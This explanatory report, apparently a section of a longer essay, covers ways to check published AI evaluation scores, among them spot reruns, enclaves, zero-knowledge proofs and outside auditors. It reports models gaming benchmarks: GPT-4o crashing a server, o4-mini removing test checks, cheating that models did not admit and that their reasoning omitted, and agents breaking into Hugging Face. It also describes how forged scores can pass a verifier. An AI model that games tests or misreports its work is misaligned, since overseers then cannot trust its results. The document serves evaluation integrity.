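**Invented scores.** The eight-item table used earlier to explain the AUC contains invented scores for two detectors that do not exist. If someone saved it as `scores.csv` and published AUCs of 0.875 and 0.719, a gap of 0.156, and the right hash and row count, the verifier program shown earlier would print "All figures match." A larger forgery takes only a few more lines of code. The forger can draw the benign scores from a bell curve and the harmful ones from the same curve shifted up by 1.63 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.875. If the two fake detectors share some of their randomness, the same items will appear hard for both, and the bootstrap interval for the gap will look natural too.

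Inspecting the numbers is unlikely to expose a careful forgery. Keita and Homan print two tables of results and ask readers to pick the real one, then reveal that they made up both. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on records of model training, fabricating parts of them by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise. Three statistical detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One of those detectors did far better on runs with corrupted training labels, reaching 98% on one type of model.

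A genuine number can also come from the wrong run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, advises readers to ask which run produced a number, because finding the same number somewhere in the results is not enough. A score receipt can help by giving a run identifier for every reported number.

**Dropped runs.** A recomputation check would miss a team that trained ten probes and reported only the best, because the file for that probe would be genuine. With the largest retraining variation that Gulati and Wunder measured, a standard deviation of 0.014, the published AUROC would be about 0.022 too high on average. That error is almost as large as the 0.026 gap between Bajwa and Poesio's two best deception probes.

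**A convenient metric or subset.** Suppose detectors A and B are equally good and a team compares them separately on 20 unrelated categories of request. The chance that at least one category gives a 95% interval entirely in A's favour is about 40%. If the team publishes only that category, the verifier will confirm the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can search through models, prompts, sampling settings and reporting choices for a favourable result, sometimes without meaning to. For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria beforehand. Releasing the full score file also helps, because readers can then see the other 19 categories.

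**Wrong labels.** Sánchez tested models from six companies on 41 questions about financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents available and three times with many irrelevant ones added. Accuracy clearly fell for four of the six models. Sánchez later found that two questions were defective, and without them the fall was clear for only two models.

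The answer key for another question required a detail that the question had not asked for. The grader accepted 12 of 36 answers, all from three models that happened to include the detail, so the faulty key created a difference between companies. A recomputation check would miss this error because it could still reproduce every table exactly from the saved results. Sánchez notes that reproducibility verifies whether results were transcribed correctly, not whether the grading criteria were right.

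**A faulty judge or scoring program.** *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could not find an answer in 56% of one model's outputs and marked them all wrong. Changing the prompt altered how many outputs the program could read, so the score depended partly on the program. In another case, a model scored a perfect 1.000 on a test where the correct options always came first, which rewards any tendency to pick the first option. A receipt can reveal the first fault by marking unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

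Another judge may also reach different verdicts. In *Beyond fabrication*, Lu and colleagues found that a second judge passed twice as many submissions as the first.

The model that answers may not be the one the researcher requested. In some of their audits, Ning and colleagues used a command-line tool with the model name set to "claude-sonnet-4-6," but the connected service sent the requests to a DeepSeek model. They disclose this and identified the model from the name in the service's replies. If they had copied the requested name into a receipt, readers would have attributed the scores to another company's model. Even the right name may be too vague. The provider gave no version of the weights for one of the DeepSeek models, so the same name could later refer to a different model.

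### Rerunning a random sample

An auditor with access to the prompts and the model can look for invented scores by rerunning some items. If a share f of the rows is false and a rerun always exposes a false row, the chance that k random reruns catch at least one is about

```
1 − (1 − f)^k
```

because each rerun has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest row. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, (1 − f)^k must be no more than 0.05.

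| Share of false rows | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the file, so spot reruns take little work relative to the size of a large evaluation. With a small file, the auditor needs slightly fewer reruns, because the same row is never drawn twice.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this formula on training runs by drawing ten segments from each run and repeating them. When 30% of a run was fake, the formula predicted that about 3% of runs would pass, and 2 to 4% did. When 10% was fake, it predicted 35%, and the measured pass rates for three types of model ranged from 31 to 49%. Nearly all the excess came from draws that happened to miss the fake segments.

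Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that both the original grader and an automated second check had accepted, and agreed with all 25. Sánchez notes that the true rate of wrongly accepted answers could still be about 13%.

A few false rows can noticeably change an AUC if the person falsifying it chooses the rows that affect it most. Suppose a test set has 742 items, half of them harmful, and 11 of the harmful items score above only a tenth of the benign ones. Giving those 11 false scores above every benign item raises the AUC by about 0.027, enough to reverse a gap like the one between Bajwa and Poesio's probes. The false rows make up only 1.5% of the file, and rerunning 59 randomly chosen items would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one.

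A test with few harmful items is easier to distort. With 50 harmful items among 1,000, changing ten rows could raise the AUC by as much as 0.2, and 59 reruns would miss all ten more than half the time.

The auditor is much more likely to catch a false row by sampling the rows that support the claim. In the 742-item example, the 11 false rows must be among the 186 harmful items with the highest scores. Drawing the 59 reruns from that group would catch at least one false row about 99% of the time. The forger could lower the scores of benign items instead, so the auditor should also sample the benign items with the lowest scores.

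Reruns need a tolerance because a language model often gives a different answer when asked again, whereas a small classifier should return almost the same score each time. If a model passes a task 80% of the time, two attempts will disagree 32% of the time. The auditor therefore has to compare the number of mismatches with the number expected if the original results were reported honestly.

Detecting a small share of false rows takes many more reruns when honest reruns don't always match the file. If they differ 2.2% of the time, like the verdicts of Lu and colleagues' judge, 149 reruns of an honest file would produce about three mismatches. If 2% of the rows were false, there would be about six, and that difference is too small to be convincing. Limiting the risks of a false accusation and of missing the fraud to 5% each would take roughly 850 reruns.

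A tolerance can also allow fabricated results to pass. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the auditor's sample included a partly fabricated segment with an error of 0.58. The run passed because the auditor accepted any error below 0.65. A team can narrow the tolerance by saving several outputs per item or, when the service provides them, by recording the probabilities a model gives its possible answers.

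The auditor should choose which rows to check only after the team has committed to the whole file. A team that knows the choice earlier can run those items honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own design, which reveals the draws in stages. Once the last draw is public, a dishonest researcher can fabricate whatever remains. Their method would also catch a single altered segment only 1.5 to 12% of the time.

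### Tasks solved by cheating

Rerunning a task may not expose cheating, because a model that looked up the answer once may do so again. The evaluator has to read the transcript to see how the model solved the task. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported the results of such a review at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute that tests AI models. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it.

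| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding solutions online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looking up the later, repaired code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabling checks to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

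In a CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. Several models found the same loopholes. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks or writing code for the specific tests, while four other models had no such cases. Those five passes alone would raise o4-mini's score by one percentage point relative to the others.

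CAISI used language models to screen the transcripts because reading them all would have taken too long. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer model received the transcript, the recorded score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5 across several reviewers. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating, but they did not check all the transcripts the models had cleared, so the percentages are minimums.

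Reading a small random sample would probably miss the rarer kinds of case. By the formula for spot reruns, a sample of 59 transcripts has a 94% chance of including at least one case of a kind that occurs in 4.8% of transcripts, but only a 16% chance if the kind occurs in 0.3%. Raising that 16% to 95% requires about 1,000 transcripts.

In more recent evaluations by the UK's AISI, every model examined for cheating tried it in some of its cybersecurity tests, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI manually reviews transcripts before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it acknowledges that its methods may work less well on more capable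 models.

Outsiders can do this kind of review only if they have transcripts. After users discovered that models could find future fixes in SWE-bench's code histories, they reviewed the published logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. For private tests, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describing the test settings and the review method.

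A team can also make some cheating visible in the scores by including tasks that have no legitimate solution. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that some leading models cheated on most of them. A score receipt could label such tasks after testing, and an arithmetic verifier could then report any that a model passed. A pass would be a reason to read that model's other transcripts, but a model that failed all the impossible tasks could still have cheated elsewhere.

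## Ways to tie scores to a real model run

An auditor can catch invented scores by rerunning a random sample of items, but needs the prompts and the model to do so. Several research groups have instead tried to produce evidence during the original run, so that readers without the prompts or the model can still tell which model produced the results. Some rely on special hardware and others on mathematical proofs.

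### Running the audit inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The processor also signs a hash of the software that the enclave loaded, using a key that nobody can extract from the chip.

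*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how an outsider can verify this signed statement, a procedure known as remote attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match software the outsider already trusts, and the statement must include a fresh random value so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

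Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves for safety benchmarks where the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't hand over the test. An audit has four steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key pair, and publishes a signed statement covering the image and the public key.
2. The developer checks the statement and uploads the model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the audit code and the test data.
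3. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them, and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from tampering with the rest of the enclave.
4. The audit code produces one aggregate result. The enclave signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes it in a public log.

Users can later ask for a similar statement showing that the model answering them has the same hash as the audited one.

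Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the model Llama-3.1-8B and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it to four bits per weight. They also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Accuracy on exam questions | Toxic outputs | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
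|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, which is actually the ratio between an ordinary processor and a GPU. A million tokens would still cost only $58 in the enclave, but they would take more than six days, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but models too large for a single GPU would still need compressing.

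A signed safety result for a compressed model is weak evidence about the original, because the enclave can certify that the small model came from the large one but not that the two behave alike. Accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU, and Singh's comparisons of compressed models suggest that even models with equal average scores can fail on different prompts.

### What an attestation leaves to trust

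Readers of an attested result still have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case AWS. Researchers have published several attacks on enclaves, and anyone who broke this one could forge a result or steal the files. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. This makes forgery harder but theft easier, because an attacker would need to break only one enclave to steal the model and the test.

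Readers also have to trust the audit code and the labels, because the enclave will sign a score even if the answer key is wrong or the model passed by cheating.

The prototype outputs a single aggregate figure, but that would be easy to change. The audit code could write a score receipt, and the enclave could sign the receipt's hash. An arithmetic verifier could then check the published figures against scores that demonstrably came from the named model.

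Each attestation covers only one run. The compressed model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three set-ups, partly because its answers involved random sampling. Someone could therefore raise the reported score by a few points by repeating the audit and publishing the best result. Preventing this still requires committing to a list of planned runs in advance, as Zhu and Chang did.

In Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications, the record contains one hash of the application as submitted and another of the cleaned-up text that the model reads. A safety team could likewise hash both the original prompt and the formatted version. An auditor with access to the prompts could then check the formatting, which can change a model's accuracy by 20 points or more.

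### Proofs of evaluation in 2024

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, and it doesn't require readers to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to benchmark results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software turns a model into arithmetic constraints that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. The developer runs the model on the test set and generates a proof for each output. Each proof includes a hash of the model's weights, so readers can confirm that the same model produced every output.

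The weights stay secret, although the proofs reveal the general type of model. A simple bundle of proofs also reveals every output. To hide the outputs, the developer can add another proof that checks all the others and discloses only the final accuracy. This takes more computation, and someone must check that the added step calculates accuracy correctly.

The cost of a single proof rose steeply with the amount of calculation:

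| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the key needed to make proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model has about a quarter as many parameters as the image generator, but proving its run took 20 times as long because it uses each parameter in many more operations. Proving one token took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 500 questions would take 16 days on the same machine, though the work can be split across several. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

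Many safety detectors are small enough for this method. A linear probe is about as simple as the regression in the table, so proving its scores on 742 items would take little more than a minute. But the probe takes a large language model's activations as input, and the proof would not show where the activations came from.

South and colleagues also consider private benchmarks. A developer could publish a hash of one and prove a model's score on it, but readers learn very little from a score on an unknown test. Comparing two models on the same hashed benchmark is more informative. A team that claims detector A beats detector B on prompts it can't release is making this kind of comparison.

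### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Many newer systems build on the sum-check protocol, which lets someone verify a huge sum without adding it up. A small example shows how it works. Take the formula

```
f(x, y) = 3 + 2x + xy
```

and suppose a prover claims that its values add up to 17 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 3, 3, 5 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier checks it in two rounds:

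1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 6 + 5x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 6 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 17. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 10, which gives 56.
2. The prover sends f(10, y), which is 23 + 10y. The verifier confirms that 23 and 33 add up to 56, then picks a random y, say 4, which gives 63. Finally the verifier works out f(10, 4) directly and also gets 63.

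A prover who falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different first formula, such as 7 + 4x. At x = 10 this gives 47 instead of the true formula's 56, and the prover would have to keep lying until the final direct calculation exposed the error. The two formulas agree only at x = 1, so the lie succeeds only if the verifier chooses 1. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens. The method saves work on large sums, since a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

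The GKR protocol, named after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this check to a layered calculation, such as a neural network. It turns a claim about the last layer's output into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the verifier already knows.

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies GKR to language models with an unusual design that splits the calculation in two. One part uses only addition and multiplication, which suits GKR, and the other supplies correction values for everything else. The proof covers only the addition-and-multiplication part and takes the correction values as given. It also leaves out the model's first step, which turns words into numbers, and its last steps, which choose the next word. The proof therefore can't by itself connect a model to a written answer or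 a score.

The method is also slow for such small models. Generating the proofs took about 18 minutes for a model with 124 million parameters and an input of eight tokens. In a test on one block of a smaller model, checking the proof took 0.207 seconds, while repeating the calculation took 0.091 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore claim no gain in speed. The method lets the verifier check a calculation against a registered model without storing the model's weights.

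The method offers no confidentiality because it publishes all the intermediate numbers. The verifier also hands some of the checking to a second computer, and the result is reliable only if different parties control that computer and the one making the proof.

### Proofs for large models in 2026

In April 2026 Bicakci judged zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, proofs of inference were possible for models of that size. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one GPU. At public rental prices, that proof costs 6.4 cents. Proving 742 responses of that length would take about 19 hours and cost $47.

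Sable covers every token of a reply, including the random sampling and the point where the reply stops, because Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number operations that always give the same result. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. But on two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on exam questions and school mathematics. A team that wants provable results would have to run its evaluation on the whole-number version and say so.

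Exact arithmetic would also let auditors do spot reruns without a tolerance. An auditor who reran the whole-number version with the recorded settings should get identical tokens, using 2% to 2.5% of the computing time a proof takes.

Sable does not hide the prompt or the reply from the person checking a proof. Each proof also leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to expose a closed model. Solberg intends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

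Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when proving runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks most likely to come next. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. This could be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-token answers, but in a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions, the missing end of a reply could contain those instructions.

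FlashProve also limits how many batches of proofs a developer can make before it must commit to the weights again. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that avoids this limit but requires storing 32 to 64 extra bytes per parameter.

Other systems are much slower or prove less. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on ordinary processors took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into pieces and keeps the proof for each piece below 4 KB. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, while an earlier full proof took 388 seconds. Each check covers only part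 of the network, so it resembles a spot rerun more than a complete proof. It also reveals some of the weights.

Most of this work protects the developer's weights, because it is meant for customers who know the prompt and want to be sure which model answered. Safety evaluations often need to protect the prompts instead, and the weights may be public. A proof that anyone can check would then have to hide the prompts and cover the scoring as well as the model's output.

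### Calculating an AUC on encrypted data

Sometimes several organisations each hold part of a test set and none may show its items to the others. *FHAUC* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) lets them calculate a joint AUC using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

The organisations agree on a list of thresholds. At each one, every organisation counts its true positives (TP), which are harmful items that score above the threshold, and its false positives (FP), which are benign items that do. It encrypts the counts and sends them to a central server. The server adds them up and calculates

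```
AUC ≈ sum over thresholds of (TP now + TP before) × (FP now − FP before)
      ÷ (2 × all positives × all negatives)
```

The result is approximate because items between the same two thresholds count as tied. For detector A's eight invented scores, thresholds at 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 give 27/32, or about 0.844, instead of the exact 0.875. The error is much smaller with 100 thresholds. It was about 0.001 on a real test of 100 items, while a method based on differential privacy gave values far outside the possible range of 0 to 1. A verifier checking the arithmetic would still have to use the same thresholds to match the published figure.

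A dishonest server could return a false AUC, so the organisations run the calculation twice. Each time, they mask their counts by multiplying them by secret random numbers and adding others, so the server can't see the counts and receives different values in each run. They then remove the effect of the masks and compare the two AUCs, which should disagree if the server departed from the agreed calculation. With 100 organisations, the server's calculation takes 0.68 seconds. The double calculation takes about twice as long as the version without the check.

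This protects the organisations from the server, but readers still have to trust the organisations. Baykara and colleagues assume that every organisation reports honest counts and that none colludes with the server. Only the organisations know the masks, so a reader can't repeat the comparison. The method would suit several safety institutes that want to pool secret test items, but it adds nothing when a single team holds all the items and readers doubt that team.

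### Letting an outsider see the evidence

A team can avoid most of these methods by giving a trusted outsider access. The outsider can check that the restricted file matches the hash in the score receipt, rerun a random sample of items, read the labels, and confirm that the team had a good reason for everything it removed. The public then gets the receipt and a signed report of what the outsider did.

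Some economics journals allow a third party with lawful access to confidential data to rerun an author's code and certify that it reproduces the published tables. A third party could certify an AI evaluation in a similar way, but would often have to accept small differences in the results, whereas the economics code usually gives the same answer every time. The developer would also need to keep the tested version of the model available.

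Outsiders with enough access can find things that recalculating the scores would miss. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the raw passes implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited the scoring on some tasks, and excluding those passes lowered the estimate to about six hours. In a test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, Apollo Research found that the model answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples. OpenAI says it has given both organisations access to such reasoning since GPT-5.

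OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's best performance, and the checks for problems such as cheating. Like the STREAM standard, the list omits per-item scores, so a report can follow it without giving readers enough to check the arithmetic.

Access also creates conflicts over secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as one side needing something that the other wants to keep secret, and a mutual privacy problem as this happening in both directions. Evaluators may need to know the exact model version or see its internal activations, which developers guard. Developers may want to watch what evaluators do, which can expose the hidden test questions.

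Outside evaluators usually test through the developer's servers and have only the developer's promise to protect their prompts, as with ARC Prize's semi-private tasks. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that could prove a developer was keeping such a promise. They add that evaluators have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer who dislikes their terms can refuse. A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets could help, if both sides can agree on one. The enclave design protects both sides without an intermediary, which is its main advantage over the inference proofs.

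In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of a model's internals each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

| Audit task | What helped most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a classifier's bias between two groups | More queries and a larger auditing network | Seeing the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
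| Detecting responses that belong to a different input | Access to internals | AUROC stayed near 0.50 with only the final predictions |
| Detecting lies by language models | Access to the layer nearest the output | AUROC of 0.92 with 100 examples and that layer, against 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no layers |

The second task is the closest to the problem of invented scores. A dishonest developer returned the model's real response to a different input, and an auditor who saw only the final prediction could do no better than guess, even with more queries. Readers of a file of yes-or-no verdicts are in much the same position. The models in this task were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to large systems.

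The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. So an outsider with full access can still miss a problem that the audit wasn't designed to find.

Developers can restrict outsiders severely. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only external investigation was done by three researchers, who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An outsider who vouches for a score receipt should publish the terms of access along with the findings. Readers also need to know who chose the sample, who paid for the work, and whether the developer could block the report.

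### Choosing a route

For a closed model and a secret test, a team today can realistically use an enclave, an outside evaluator, or both. Combining them works well because the enclave can show which files produced the scores, and the evaluator can judge whether those files contain a sensible test. If the weights are public and only the prompts are secret, an approved auditor can rerun a sample directly. In that case, a proof adds little unless the auditor lacks suitable hardware.

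| Route | What stays hidden | What readers can establish | What they still have to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score receipt alone | Prompts, outputs and weights | The figures follow from the scores | The evaluator, for everything before the scores | Seconds to minutes on a laptop |
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | Weights from the auditor; test and audit code from the developer | These files produced this result | The hardware vendor, the audit code and the labels | 2.2 times an ordinary processor; about 48 times a GPU |
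| Zero-knowledge evaluation (South and colleagues) | Weights, and outputs with an extra proof | One fixed model produced the results | The cryptography, the choice of test and the labels | 46 minutes per token for a model with 250,000 parameters |
| GKR proof (Liang and colleagues) | Nothing | Part of a registered model's calculation is correct | The model's registrar, and two computers under separate control | 18 minutes for eight tokens with 124 million parameters |
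| Sable (Solberg) | Nothing | A whole-number version of the model produced every token | The cryptography and the closeness of that version to the original | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens with 32 billion parameters |
| FlashProve | Weights | By default, one next token is correct | The cryptography, and the evaluator for the rest of the reply | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU |
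| Encrypted AUC (Baykara and colleagues) | Each organisation's items and counts | The organisations, but not the public, can check the server's calculation | Every organisation's counts, and no collusion with the server | 0.68 seconds for 100 organisations |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the access agreement keeps from the public | A trusted person checked a sample, the labels and the redactions | The evaluator's competence and independence | Days of expert time, plus the reruns |
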